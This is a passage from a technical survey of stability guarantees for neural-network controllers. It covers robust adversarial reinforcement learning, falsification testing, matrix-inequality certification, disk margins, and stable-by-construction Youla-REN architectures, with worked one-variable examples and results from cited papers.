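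The comparisons under the adversary also need some caution. A cost of 16.3 may mean that the controller resists disturbances well, or that gradient ascent failed to find damaging ones. The costs are averages with no measure of spread, so they don't show how much results would change in a second training run.

### Running time

Robust MPC had the same average cost as robust LQR, to the printed precision, on all six systems where both ran. Robust MPC took between 602 and 3,349 seconds to run the 50 test episodes on a laptop, while robust LQR took less than a second.

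| System | Robust MPC (s) | Projected PPO (s) | Plain PPO (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random NLDI, D = 0 | 718 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Random NLDI, D ≠ 0 | 825 | 25.4 | 0.83 |
| Cart-pole | 647 | 13.4 | 0.84 |
| Quadrotor | 3,349 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| Microgrid | 602 | 10.3 | 0.79 |
| Random PLDI | 819 | 64.0 | 0.76 |

The ReLU projection adds about a tenth of a second to the whole test, and the iterative solvers add between 9 and 63 seconds. The microgrid has D = 0, so it could have used the ReLU formula, but its time suggests that it used the cone solver.

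Fifty episodes of 200 steps contain 10,000 decisions, so robust MPC averaged 65 milliseconds per decision on the cart-pole, which has a 50-millisecond time step, and 335 milliseconds on the quadrotor, which has a 20-millisecond time step. It was too slow to control either system in real time on that laptop. The projected networks averaged at most 6.4 milliseconds per decision, although this average can understate the delay of a single decision when episodes run in parallel.

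Training takes more time. On the random NLDI with D ≠ 0, projected PPO took 19 hours to train and plain PPO took under two. Even so, computing the test adversaries took most of the experiments' running time.

### Training against an adversary without a proof

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats the gap between simulation and reality as an extra force, as H-infinity control does. Sampling every possible force is infeasible, so RARL trains a second network, the adversary, to find the harmful ones. The controller receives a reward at each step, and the adversary receives the negative of that reward. The controller learns for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against the fixed controller, and the cycle repeats. The designer chooses where the adversary pushes and how hard, because a adversary that is too weak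 reduces the method to ordinary training, and one that is too strong leaves the controller with no successes to learn from.

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated machines, training 50 controllers for each from different random seeds. In tests without disturbances, the best RARL controller scored higher than the best ordinary one on a two-legged walker (5,854 against 5,418) and a running robot (5,444 against 5,093), and about the same on the other three. The researchers then trained a new adversary against each finished controller, and the RARL controllers did better than the ordinary ones. The adversaries also used tactics that a hand-written test might omit. For example, when the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed it in the direction of motion, so the cart had to go even faster or drop the pole.

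In Donti and colleagues' experiments, RARL roughly matched robust LQR under the adversary on the cart-pole and quadrotor. On the microgrid, its adversarial cost was 2.17, compared with 8.91 for the projected network. But it became unstable on both random NLDIs and on the PLDI, and was often unstable during training.

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can happen on a plant with a single state variable and exact gradients:

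x_(t+1) = 2.7x_t − 0.45u_t − 0.15w_t.

When the controller applies u = −Kx and the adversary applies the disturbance w = −Lx, each step multiplies the state x by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The controller minimises the sum over time of x² + u² − 2.07w², and the adversary maximises it. The last term penalises the adversary for larger disturbances.

Suppose training starts from K = −4.6. Without a disturbance, each step multiplies the state by 0.63, so this controller looks safe. But as the adversary raises L towards 2.47, the factor approaches 1 and the cost grows without limit, despite the penalty on the disturbance. The adversary therefore has no best response, and following the gradient destabilises the loop.

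Starting from K = −6.6 avoids that problem, because the penalty on the disturbance now outweighs what the adversary could gain by destabilising the loop. The adversary's best response is L = −2.56. If L then stays fixed while the controller learns for too long, the controller itself destabilises the loop. The disturbance grows with the state, and the objective subtracts 2.07w², so the controller can drive its cost towards minus infinity by letting the state grow. This happens as K approaches −2.92.

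Zhang and colleagues prove that a different schedule for adversarial training avoids both failures for linear plants with quadratic costs. It updates the controller one small step at a time and recomputes the adversary's best response after each step. The starting controller must already be stable against the worst adversary, which can be checked with a semidefinite program.

Later work on neural networks has mostly tried to limit the adversary or stabilise training. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe that on plants that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and they add a constraint related to the L2 gain. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) make the adversary more capable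 gradually. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute unstable training to the adversary changing before the controller has finished adapting to it. They combine several networks that estimate future reward, so that errors in any one of them matter less.

RACER, a newer method from the same group, weakens the adversary when the robot is close to falling, because a robot that always falls learns little. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, tested it with an adversary trained against the frozen controller. RACER scored about 40 points higher than RARL on each of three locomotion tasks, but the standard deviations over five seeds ranged from 27 to 191, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

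Lee and Lee used twenty seeds and obtained a clearer result. Their objective divides the controller's cost by the disturbance's energy, so pushing harder helps the adversary only if it raises the cost by a larger proportion than the energy. On a double pendulum under a constant force of 4, their controllers fell in 8 per cent of episodes, while those of the main comparison methods, including RARL, fell in 54 to 100 per cent. On the easier single pendulum, their method did worse than RARL, and RARL barely improved on ordinary training (28.48 against 28.76 under the largest force). Training with random forces beat RARL on the double pendulum for forces up to 2, so a learned adversary is not automatically better than a random one.

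*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses RARL with PPO to train controllers for small aircraft, and *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) expands a ship controller's training set with scenarios in which the controller failed. These methods can make a controller more robust, but performing well against a training adversary does not guarantee stability under worst-case disturbances.

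### What an adversarial test can establish

Falsification is the search for a case that breaks a specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that it is easier than verification because the search need not be exhaustive and requires fewer assumptions about the system. A single trajectory that starts in the certified region and fails to converge under disturbances within the bound refutes a claim of stability.

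If a controller's proof is correct, a trajectory that violates the guarantee points to an error outside the proof, such as in the code, the solver or the time step. Robust MPC became unstable on the quadrotor under the adversary, which Donti and colleagues attribute to numerical problems rather than to the theory.

Finding no failure proves much less than finding one. If 50 episodes with random starts and disturbances all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent at the same confidence takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. Neither bound limits how much harm a worst-case disturbance could do.

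A targeted search finds larger errors than random sampling, as *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) demonstrates for a simulated wave-based device that runs a neural network. In one setting, the largest error among 200 random samples was 2.90, and the search found 5.77. But a search cannot show that it has reached the maximum. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) notes that fuzzing, which tries many random or heuristically chosen inputs, gives no bound on how far the worst observed case is from the true worst case.

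A test can even miss a failure that lies in the state's path. Suppose a policy for the one-variable plant applies u = −2x everywhere except in a narrow band between x = 0.700 and x = 0.701, where it applies u = −1.4x. Under w = 0.5x, the state shrinks above the band and grows inside it, so a state that starts at 1 gets stuck at 0.701. A simulation with a time step of 0.01 moves the state by about 0.0035 per step near the band. The simulated state therefore jumps across the band, sometimes after a step or two inside it, and the policy passes the test. With a time step of 0.001, the simulated state gets stuck. The projection would exclude this policy because −1.4x is not an allowed action.

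### A test protocol

A reviewer can apply the following steps to any controller that comes with a stability guarantee.

1. Write down the claim before running anything. It should state the set of plants, the starting region, the disturbance bound, the guaranteed convergence rate and how often the controller updates.

2. Check the certificate without simulating. Compute the eigenvalues of the final matrices, and confirm that the level set containing the starting states lies inside the region where the disturbance bound holds.

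3. Measure average cost over several training runs and report the spread. Include robust LQR, to show what the network gains, and the same network without its guarantee, to show what the guarantee costs.

4. Freeze each finished controller and fit a separate adversary to it. Give every adversary the same computing budget, several random starts and more than one horizon. Record ‖w‖ next to its limit, because a failure under an oversized disturbance refutes nothing.

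5. Run the same adversary against a controller that is known to fail, such as u = −1.2x in the one-variable plant. If the adversary cannot break that one, its failure to break the network means little.

6. At every step, compare V(x(t)) with e^(−αt)V(x(0)). This reveals a violation long before the cost explodes. Then shorten the time step. A violation that comes only from the time step should shrink, while one that comes from a coding error or a false bound will usually remain.

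7. Report stability and adversarial cost separately, with the worst episode as well as the average. Describe the adversarial cost as the highest found, not as the worst case.

8. Rerun every recorded failure on the final controller. *DreamTest* (2026) identifies two ways in which tests of learned controllers miscount: they keep failures recorded against earlier versions of the controller, and they start searches from known failures and then count the same ones again. It counts only new failures of the final version.

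9. Raise the disturbance beyond its bound until the controller fails, and report where that happens. In Lee and Lee's double-pendulum test, the adversary's forces in training went up to 5. Their controllers fell in 8 per cent of episodes at a force of 4 and in 78 per cent at a force of 6.

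## Constraining the network's weights with matrix inequalities

The projection of Donti and colleagues corrects the network's action at every state, so it must run as long as the machine does, and it requires the full state. A second approach instead uses an optimiser during training to keep the network's weights inside a set for which a stability proof exists. The trained network then runs without correction and can use partial measurements.

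### Replacing each neuron with an inequality

Most of what a neural network computes is linear. Each neuron forms a weighted sum v of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to get its output q. Two common activation functions, ReLU and tanh, both satisfy

q(v − q) ≥ 0.

For ReLU, q equals either v or zero, so the product is always zero. For tanh, q lies between zero and v, which is the same sector bound that described the pendulum's sine term. A proof that uses only this inequality, not the activation function's formula, can treat a neuron like an uncertain part of the plant.

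In the one-variable plant, take the policy u = −ax − bq with q = tanh(x) and b ≥ 0. With V = x², the S-procedure adds multiples of the two known inequalities, q(x − q) ≥ 0 and 0.25x² − w² ≥ 0, to V̇ + V:

V̇ + V + 2bq(x − q) + 2(0.25x² − w²) = (4 − 2a)x² − 2(w − x/2)² − 2bq².

If a is at least 2, the right side is never positive, so V̇ ≤ −V. Training can then give the neuron as much extra push as is useful. If b is negative, the neuron weakens the push, and a must be at least 2 + |b|.

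The sector also contains q = 0, so this proof must hold even if the neuron contributes nothing. The policy u = −x − 2tanh(x) has a gain of 3 near the target, but it fails the test because a = 1. This result is correct because tanh levels off, and beyond |x| ≈ 4 the worst disturbance drives the state away. A narrower sector gives a local proof. For |x| ≤ 1.9, tanh(x) lies between 0.5x and x, so the total gain is at least 2.

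### Stored energy and integral constraints

Junnarkar and colleagues write the whole controller as a linear system connected to its activation functions φ:

ẋₖ = Aₖxₖ + B₁q + B₂y, v = C₁xₖ + D₁₁q + D₁₂y, u = C₂xₖ + D₂₁q + D₂₂y, with q = φ(v).

Here y is the measurement, and xₖ is the controller's memory, which helps when the sensors miss part of the plant's state. D₁₁ carries signals from neuron to neuron. In an ordinary layered network, it passes each layer's output only to the next layer. The plant has the same form, with its uncertain terms in place of the neurons. Joining the plant and controller gives one linear system connected to one block that contains everything nonlinear or unknown.

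Some parts of that block have memory, so they need the integral quadratic constraints described earlier. Suppose an unmodelled motor lag turns a command v into a force q according to q̇ = −q + v. The derivative of q² is −2q² + 2qv, which is at most v² − q². Integrating from rest gives

∫(v² − q²) dt ≥ q(T)² ≥ 0 for every end time T.

The force's total energy up to any time T therefore never exceeds the command's. A constraint is "hard" if it holds for every finite T and "soft" if it holds only over infinite time. Junnarkar and colleagues use hard constraints because their proof follows the state up to an arbitrary finite time.

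The calculation for the lag is an example of a dissipation inequality:

S(x(T)) − S(x(0)) ≤ ∫ s(w, z) dt, from time 0 to T.

The storage function S is never negative and acts as stored energy. The supply rate s acts as the power that enters from outside, and it depends on the disturbance w and a chosen output z. For the lag, S is q² and the supply rate is v² − q². The designer selects a guarantee by choosing s:

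- s = γ²‖w‖² − ‖z‖² limits the L2 gain to γ.
- s = wᵀz gives passivity, a property that survives when passive systems are connected in feedback.
- s = 0 means that the storage never rises. With S positive away from the target, this proves Lyapunov stability but not convergence.

An earlier discrete-time method by Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, does prove convergence. It requires the storage to fall to at most ρ² times its previous value at each step, so after k steps the state's distance from the target is at most a constant multiple of ρᵏ.

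With S = xᵀPx, the condition that proves a dissipation inequality is

Ṡ + [v; q]ᵀM[v; q] ≤ s(w, z) for all x, q and w.

The matrix M combines the constraints on the plant and on every neuron, each with its own multiplier. Integrating both sides of the condition and dropping the M term, whose integral is never negative, gives the dissipation inequality. Since v, z and ẋ are linear in x, q and w, the condition is a matrix inequality. If the network's weights are fixed, it is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) in P and the multipliers, so a solver can check it directly.

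### Making the search for weights convex

Training also changes the weights, and the condition is not convex in the weights, P and the multipliers together. A single neuron shows why. Take the one-variable plant without a disturbance, the policy u = −ax − bq with q = φ(cx), and V = px². With λ as the neuron's multiplier, the condition is

2p(1 − a)x² − 2pbxq + 2λcxq − 2λq² ≤ 0.

The unknowns multiply one another in the products pa, pb and λc. Now substitute x = z/p and define s = 1/p, y = a/p and n = λc/p. The condition becomes

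2(s − y)z² + 2(n − b)zq − 2λq² ≤ 0 for all z and q,

which is linear in the new unknowns s, y, b, n and λ. A solver can therefore find them together, and the original weights follow from a = y/s and c = n/(λs).

This is the same change of variables that replaced K with Y = KS for robust LQR, except that the neuron adds one more product to replace with a new variable. A controller with memory and partial measurements needs a longer version, which uses blocks of both P and P⁻¹. Junnarkar and colleagues adapted it from a 1997 method for linear H-infinity controllers by Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali. They prove that the new condition is equivalent to the old one when the controller has as many states as the plant and the constraints on the plant are fixed, so in that case the change of variables excludes no controller that the original condition could certify.

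### The training loop

Junnarkar and colleagues alternate between improving the reward and restoring the certificate:

1. A reinforcement-learning step (PPO in their experiments) changes the weights.
2. A solver looks for a P and multipliers that certify the new weights. If it finds them, training continues with those weights.
3. If it does not, the program converts the weights to the convex variables and finds a nearby certified point. This supplies a new P and new multipliers.
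4. With these held fixed, a last semidefinite program finds the certified weights closest to those from step 1.

Step 4 is included because two controllers can be close in the convex variables but far apart in their weights. Junnarkar and colleagues found that the newer loop varied less between random seeds and had fewer sudden drops in reward than the 2022 method, which trained directly in the convex variables. In step 3, they accept a point slightly farther away than the nearest one (5 per cent farther in one experiment) because the nearest point can make the matrices in the conversion almost impossible to invert accurately.

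With this method, the guarantee holds only for weights that have passed the check, whereas with action projection it holds even for an untrained network. A designer can save time by skipping steps 2 to 4 in some iterations, but must complete them before using the controller on a machine.

### Results on a pendulum and a flexible rod

The first test is an upright pendulum whose controller measures only the angle. The reward penalises only squared torque, not falling. Two unconstrained networks therefore learned to apply no torque and let the pendulum fall. The certified network, with 16 tanh neurons, kept the pendulum stable with about a tenth of the torque penalty of a linear controller with the same guarantee. It also took longer to bring the pendulum upright, since the reward did not penalise slowness. The sine term's sector bound holds for angles up to π, so the guarantee covers only starting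 states in a level set of S that stays within that range.

Cost rose with network size. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible cost, the mean over three seeds was 0.00 with 8 neurons, 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32, and Junnarkar and colleagues report unstable training at the largest size. Restoring the certificate only every 20 iterations raised the cost to 0.23. The standard setting was included in three comparisons, and its mean ranged from 0.02 to 0.05, so differences of about 0.03 mean little.

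The second test is the cart with a flexible metal rod. The design model represents the rod's bending by an uncertain block. The controller measures only the position of the rod's tip. The guarantee is that the L2 gain from a disturbance in the motor force to the rigid model's state is at most 0.99. (The printed supply rate contains 0.99 where the definition calls for 0.99², which would make the limit 0.995.) The certified network earned much more reward than the linear controller and almost as much as the same network without constraints. The unconstrained networks again failed to stabilise the plant, because the reward heavily favoured small forces.

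Junnarkar and colleagues also tried a method that takes less computation because it solves no semidefinite programs during training. It penalizes the training objective whenever the matrix in the stability condition has a positive eigenvalue. A designer can still check the condition once after training, and the finished controllers passed this check in both tests. On the pendulum, the penalty worked about as well as the projection. On the rod, controllers trained with the penalty earned about a quarter as much reward as those trained with the projection. Weaker penalties led to higher reward there, but the resulting controllers failed the check.

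### Guaranteeing a disk margin

Aviation regulators often state robustness requirements as margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the control signal can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the corresponding limit on its phase shift. A loop can have large values of both and still fail when gain and phase change slightly at the same time. The disk margin covers simultaneous changes. It multiplies the control signal by

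f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2),

where δ is any complex number smaller than α in magnitude, and requires the loop to remain stable for every such f. (The general definition has a second parameter that skews the disk towards higher or lower gains.)

A disk margin of α = 0.353 allows the gain to vary between 0.70 and 1.43 times its modelled value, or the phase to shift by 20 degrees. In the one-variable plant without a disturbance, the policy u = −kx has a disk margin of α = 2(k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 0.18 for k = 1.2, 0.353 for k = 1.43 and 0.67 for k = 2.

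*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) replaces δ with an uncertain block that may be nonlinear and time-varying and has an L2 gain below α. The block joins the neurons in M, and the training loop stays essentially the same. On the cart with the flexible rod, with α = 0.353, the certified network earned a reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000. A linear controller with the same margin earned about 1,500, and unconstrained networks earned about 3,000.

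The margin in this test applies to a rigid model of the rod, so it does not prove that the flexible rod is stable. According to the paper's equations, a rapidly alternating force moves the flexible rod's tip about an eighth as far as the rigid model's tip, and in the opposite direction. That corresponds to f ≈ −0.13, well outside the disk. The version with the L2-gain guarantee does not have this gap because its uncertain block is large enough to include the bending.

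### The price of the approximation

This approach suits plants that action projection handles poorly. It needs neither the full state nor a solver at run time, and it can cover unmodelled dynamics such as the bending rod. Motor saturation also satisfies a sector bound, so the plant's uncertain block can include it.

The main weakness of the sector bound is that it allows many functions besides the real activation. Consider a network with two ReLU neurons, q₁ = ReLU(x) and q₂ = ReLU(−x), and the policy u = −2.5q₁ + 2.5q₂. This policy is exactly u = −2.5x, which is stable under every allowed disturbance. But the two sector bounds also allow q₁ = q₂ = 0, which leaves the unstable plant ẋ = x, so no certificate exists. The same policy written as a direct linear term is easy to certify. The approximation therefore matters less during training, which can move the weights towards a form that can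 be certified, than when a designer has to check a finished network.

The other weakness is that the method scales poorly with network size. Junnarkar and colleagues estimate that the computation in each projection grows as the sixth power of the number of plant states plus neurons. By that estimate, going from 16 neurons to 256 with a two-state plant multiplies the computation by almost nine million. The computation for the check in step 2 grows more slowly, roughly as the fourth power of the number of neurons.

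### Describing the activation exactly

ReLU also satisfies stronger conditions than the sector bound:

q ≥ 0, q − v ≥ 0 and q(q − v) = 0.

For each v, only the true output satisfies all three conditions, so the two-neuron network above has only one possible action, −2.5x. A set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities is called semialgebraic, and sum-of-squares programs can search for a Lyapunov function over such a set. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) extends this method, which earlier work had applied to networks of up to several hundred neurons. The Lyapunov function can depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state, so it can change shape where a neuron switches on.

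No polynomial equation describes tanh exactly. Detailleur and colleagues therefore propose replacing it with cx/√(1 + (cx)²), where c = 1.171, which has nearly the same shape and an exact polynomial description. The designer has to train the network with the new function, because the description is only approximate for a network already trained with tanh.

Detailleur and colleagues also address a problem with local stability proofs, which is that a function can decrease at every step from within a region even when the system is unstable. For example, if x doubles at every step, the function V = (x² − 4)²/5 decreases at every step that starts in |x| ≤ 0.5, except at the target, x = 0. This decrease doesn't prove stability, because V has a peak at the target and the state soon leaves the interval. Earlier methods avoided such functions by allowing only simple forms such as xᵀPx. Detailleur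 and colleagues allow richer functions but require the state to stay in the region, and then enlarge the region step by step.

In one test, Detailleur and colleagues certified a network with two layers of five ReLU neurons that imitated a predictive controller on an unstable two-state plant. The certified region was smaller than the set of states from which the predictive controller could find a plan, but it included some states outside that set. The exact description makes the optimisation much larger. With two extra neurons for the motor limit, the method's polynomials have 30 variables, and a full sixth-degree polynomial would need a matrix with 5,456 rows, so they kept only some of the terms. Some difficulty is unavoidable because deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even with a single neuron.

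### Comparing a trained network with a trusted loop

A designer who already has a trained network may want to know how far it can stray from a controller that engineers trust. Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, compare the real loop with a linear reference loop that starts from the same state. They split the difference between the two controllers' actions into two parts:

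- The network responds differently because the real state x differs from the reference state x̂. By the mean value theorem, this part equals the network's Jacobian, at some point between the two states, times x − x̂.
- The network differs from the trusted controller even at the same state. This part is a linear term plus a remainder, which an integral quadratic constraint bounds.

The activation functions enter the analysis only through the range of the Jacobian and the size of the remainder, not through a separate sector bound for each neuron. A matrix inequality limits the energy of the difference between the loops' outputs to γ² times the combined energy of the reference signal and x̂. A second inequality limits the peak difference, which stability alone does not limit.

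For a single-link robot arm with a 13-neuron controller, Zenati and Aouf report γ = 0.04, which would mean very close tracking. Their printed network values are inconsistent with this bound. They give the network's torque a slope of 11.21 with respect to the arm's angle at zero, while gravity's restoring slope is only −10, so the linearised loop would be unstable and no finite γ could hold.

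## Building stability into the architecture

Junnarkar and colleagues have to solve semidefinite programs during training because many choices of a network's weights have no stability certificate. A third approach structures the controller so that every choice of weights gives a stable loop. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the network without constraints, and the designer can stop training at any point without losing stability. The approach needs a controller that already stabilises the plant, a model of the plant that runs inside the controller, and a stable network.

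### Reacting only to prediction errors

In the one-variable plant, let the policy be u = −2x + ũ, where the network supplies the extra action ũ. The controller also simulates the plant without its disturbance and gives the simulation the same ũ:

plant: ẋ = −x + ũ + w

model: dx̂/dt = −x̂ + ũ

The network's only input is the prediction error e = x − x̂. Subtracting the two equations gives

ė = −e + w.

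The extra action cancels out of e because it moves the plant and the model equally, so the network's output never feeds back into its input. If the outside force w has finite energy, so does e. A stable network then produces an extra action with finite energy, and the base policy keeps the energy of x finite.

This holds however strongly the network reacts. For example, ũ = 100e is safe, whereas ũ = 100x would give ẋ = 99x + w, which is unstable.

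Control engineers call this structure the Youla parameterisation, or Youla–Kučera parameterisation, after the two researchers who developed it independently for linear systems in the 1970s. If the sensors miss part of the state, an observer takes the place of the model. An observer is a simulation that uses each new measurement y to correct its estimate. Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, show that the action still cancels for a linear plant. The estimation error x̃ follows

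x̃ₜ₊₁ = (A − LC)x̃ₜ + d_x − Ld_y,

where d_x and d_y are the disturbances to the state and the measurement, C maps the state to the measurement, and L sets the strength of the correction. The action appears nowhere in this equation.

### When the model is wrong

The cancellation requires w to be independent of the state. In the running example, w can be as large as 0.5|x|, so it depends on x, which depends on ũ. The network therefore influences its own input. Pries and Ryll (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* that any error in the model has the same effect.

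The small-gain argument shows when this path is harmless. Let ‖·‖ be the square root of a signal's energy up to some time T, and suppose that for every T

‖e‖ ≤ μ‖ũ‖ + c and ‖ũ‖ ≤ γ‖e‖.

The mismatch gain μ measures how strongly the extra action affects the prediction error, and γ is the network's gain. The constant c covers outside disturbances and the starting state. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives ‖e‖ ≤ μγ‖e‖ + c. If μγ < 1, then

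‖e‖ ≤ c/(1 − μγ).

This bound does not depend on T, so the total energy of e is finite, and so are the energies of ũ and x. If the mismatch gain is 0.2, the network gain γ can be any value below 5. The bound grows as γ approaches 5, from 5c at γ = 4 to 50c at γ = 4.9.

For the one-variable plant with |w| ≤ δ|x|, the system ẋ = −x + (input) has an L2 gain of 1. Starting from rest, therefore, ‖x‖ ≤ ‖ũ‖ + δ‖x‖, so ‖x‖ ≤ ‖ũ‖/(1 − δ). The same gain bound also gives ‖e‖ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ δ‖x‖, so the mismatch gain is μ = δ/(1 − δ). The table compares the resulting limit with the limit for a network that receives x directly.

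| Disturbance bound δ | Gain limit, network receives e | Gain limit, network receives x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 0 | none | 1 |

These limits are exact. With δ = 1/6, ũ = 5e and w = x/6, the state stays constant once e = x/6. A stronger base policy allows the network more freedom. With u = −3x + ũ and δ = 0.5, the limit rises from 1 to 6.

### Networks that are stable for any weights

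The network needs memory to make good use of past prediction errors, and memory can make a network unstable. Most of this work requires the network to be contracting. Two copies that receive the same inputs but start from different internal states ξᵃ and ξᵇ must then converge at an exponential rate:

|ξᵃₜ − ξᵇₜ| ≤ Kαᵗ|ξᵃ₀ − ξᵇ₀|, for some K > 0 and α < 1.

Contraction alone doesn't ensure that a system settles at the target. The system ξₜ₊₁ = 0.5ξₜ + 1 is contracting, but it settles at 2 rather than 0. Similarly, a network with constant bias terms can produce a nonzero action when the prediction error is zero, which moves the plant's resting point. To keep the resting point at the target, the designer has to make the network's output zero at rest.

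A network with one neuron shows how to guarantee contraction without constraining training:

ξₜ₊₁ = aξₜ + b·ReLU(ξₜ) + eₜ.

A continuous scalar map whose slope is a for negative ξ and a + b for positive ξ is contracting exactly when both slopes lie between −1 and 1. A gradient step on a and b could break this condition. Training can avoid this by adjusting two unrestricted numbers θ₁ and θ₂ instead, with a = tanh θ₁ and b = tanh θ₂ − tanh θ₁. The slopes are then tanh θ₁ and tanh θ₂, which always lie between −1 and 1.

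Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, do the same for whole matrices. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has the same structure as Junnarkar and colleagues' controller, but in discrete time and with constant bias terms. Its memory ξ and neuron outputs q follow

ξₜ₊₁ = Aξₜ + B₁qₜ + B₂eₜ + b₁

qₜ = φ(C₁ξₜ + D₁₁qₜ + D₁₂eₜ + b₂)

The name comes from the second line, where q appears on both sides, so the computer must find a q that makes the two sides equal. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and the computer can evaluate them in order. Revay and colleagues found that this simpler version often performs about as well. RENs include ordinary feedforward networks and all stable linear systems as special cases.

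The contraction proof applies the previous section's method to the difference between two trajectories. For an activation function with a slope between 0 and 1, the differences Δv and Δq in a neuron's input and output satisfy Δq(Δv − Δq) ≥ 0. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) gives the resulting condition, which requires a matrix P ≻ 0 and a diagonal matrix Λ of positive multipliers such that

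[α²P, −C₁ᵀΛ; −ΛC₁, 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ] − [A, B₁]ᵀP[A, B₁] ≻ 0.

The lower-right block also guarantees that the equation for q has exactly one solution, as *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) notes.

The weights can be constructed to satisfy this inequality automatically, so training never has to check it. For any matrix X and a small ε > 0, the matrix XᵀX + εI has only positive eigenvalues. Training can therefore adjust X freely, while the program uses the blocks of XᵀX + εI as the blocks of the matrix in a rearranged form of the inequality and solves for the weights. A similar construction limits the difference between two outputs to at most a chosen multiple γ of the difference between the two inputs. Systems with such a limit are called Lipschitz.

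Building stability into the architecture saves a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that solves a semidefinite program at every gradient step. With 20 neurons, one pass of training took 0.03 seconds instead of 0.64, and with 140 neurons it took 0.18 seconds instead of 36.76. They also trained by random search, which perturbs the weights at random and tracks the cost, and every controller tried in the search was stable by construction.

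### Which controllers the structure covers

With an exact model and full measurements, the Youla structure can often guarantee stability without excluding the best controllers. Suppose the plant is already stable, and some other controller keeps it stable. In that loop, a stable map from the disturbances determines every action. The Youla controller can reconstruct each disturbance by subtracting the predicted state from the measured one, so a network that implements the same map produces the same actions.

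The details depend on the plant, the sensors and the kind of stability. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves or collects the first four results in the table. The last is from *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024). All five assume an exact model and a suitable base controller.

| Plant and measurements | Kind of stability | Every stable network is safe | Structure covers all such controllers |
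|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, partial state | Contracting and Lipschitz | Yes | Yes |
| Nonlinear, full state | Contracting and Lipschitz | Yes | Yes |
| Nonlinear, partial state | Finite gain | Yes | Yes, if the base controller has finite gain |
| Nonlinear, partial state | Contracting and Lipschitz | No | Yes, for a standard form of observer and base controller |
| Nonlinear and already stable, full state | Finite energy | Yes | Yes |

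The "No" in the fourth row rests on a counterexample with a single state:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5|xₜ| + uₜ + wₜ.

The observer runs the same equation without w. Its error changes by 0.5|x| − 0.5|x̂| + w, and the absolute values keep the action's effect from cancelling. With the network u = min(2.5 − 5e, 0) and a constant disturbance of 2, two different starting states lead to different long-run motions, so the loop is not contracting. But the motions stay bounded. Barbara and colleagues prove that, in general, the disturbed state settles into a tube around the undisturbed path, with a radius proportional to the largest disturbance.

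The problem is easy to fix in this example because the sensor measures the whole state. If the controller restarts its prediction from the measured state at every step, the prediction error equals the previous disturbance, and the second row of the table applies.

The choice of network also affects which controllers the architecture can represent. Wang and colleagues prove that a large enough recurrent equilibrium network (REN) can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz system as closely as desired, for inputs up to a fixed size. Furieri and colleagues allow a broader class of stable systems and did not know whether RENs could approximate all of them. If the model is wrong, the small-gain limit excludes some controllers that would be stable.

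### Tests of Youla-REN

Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Youla-REN*, combined the Youla structure with a REN and tested it on a linearised cart-pole whose pole had an unknown mass between 0.2 and 2 times the cart's. They estimated that the system would remain stable with a network gain of up to 60 if the network received the prediction error, but only up to about 6 if it received the state.

The benchmark was the cost of an LQR controller that knew the true mass. Youla-REN came within 0.55 per cent of it. Two standard recurrent networks in the same structure, but without a gain limit, had costs 7.72 and 9.31 per cent above it. From starting positions outside the training range, their gaps grew to between 12 and 17 per cent, while Youla-REN stayed close to optimal. A third network, with ReLU neurons and no gain limit, made the loop unstable.

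When Wang and Manchester penalised only control effort, as Junnarkar and colleagues did in their pendulum test, Youla-REN still learned to stabilise the cart-pole with little force. However, the state sometimes settled away from the target.

Barbara and colleagues trained controllers on the two-state example from Doyle's 1978 paper, in simulations lasting 100 seconds. A REN that received the raw measurements sometimes looked stable for those 100 seconds and then diverged in longer tests. Youla-REN stayed stable and came close to the optimal cost. This result depends heavily on the model being exact. By Doyle's formula, the optimal continuous-time controller for their cost and noise settings fails if the actuator is 0.003 per cent stronger than the model assumes.

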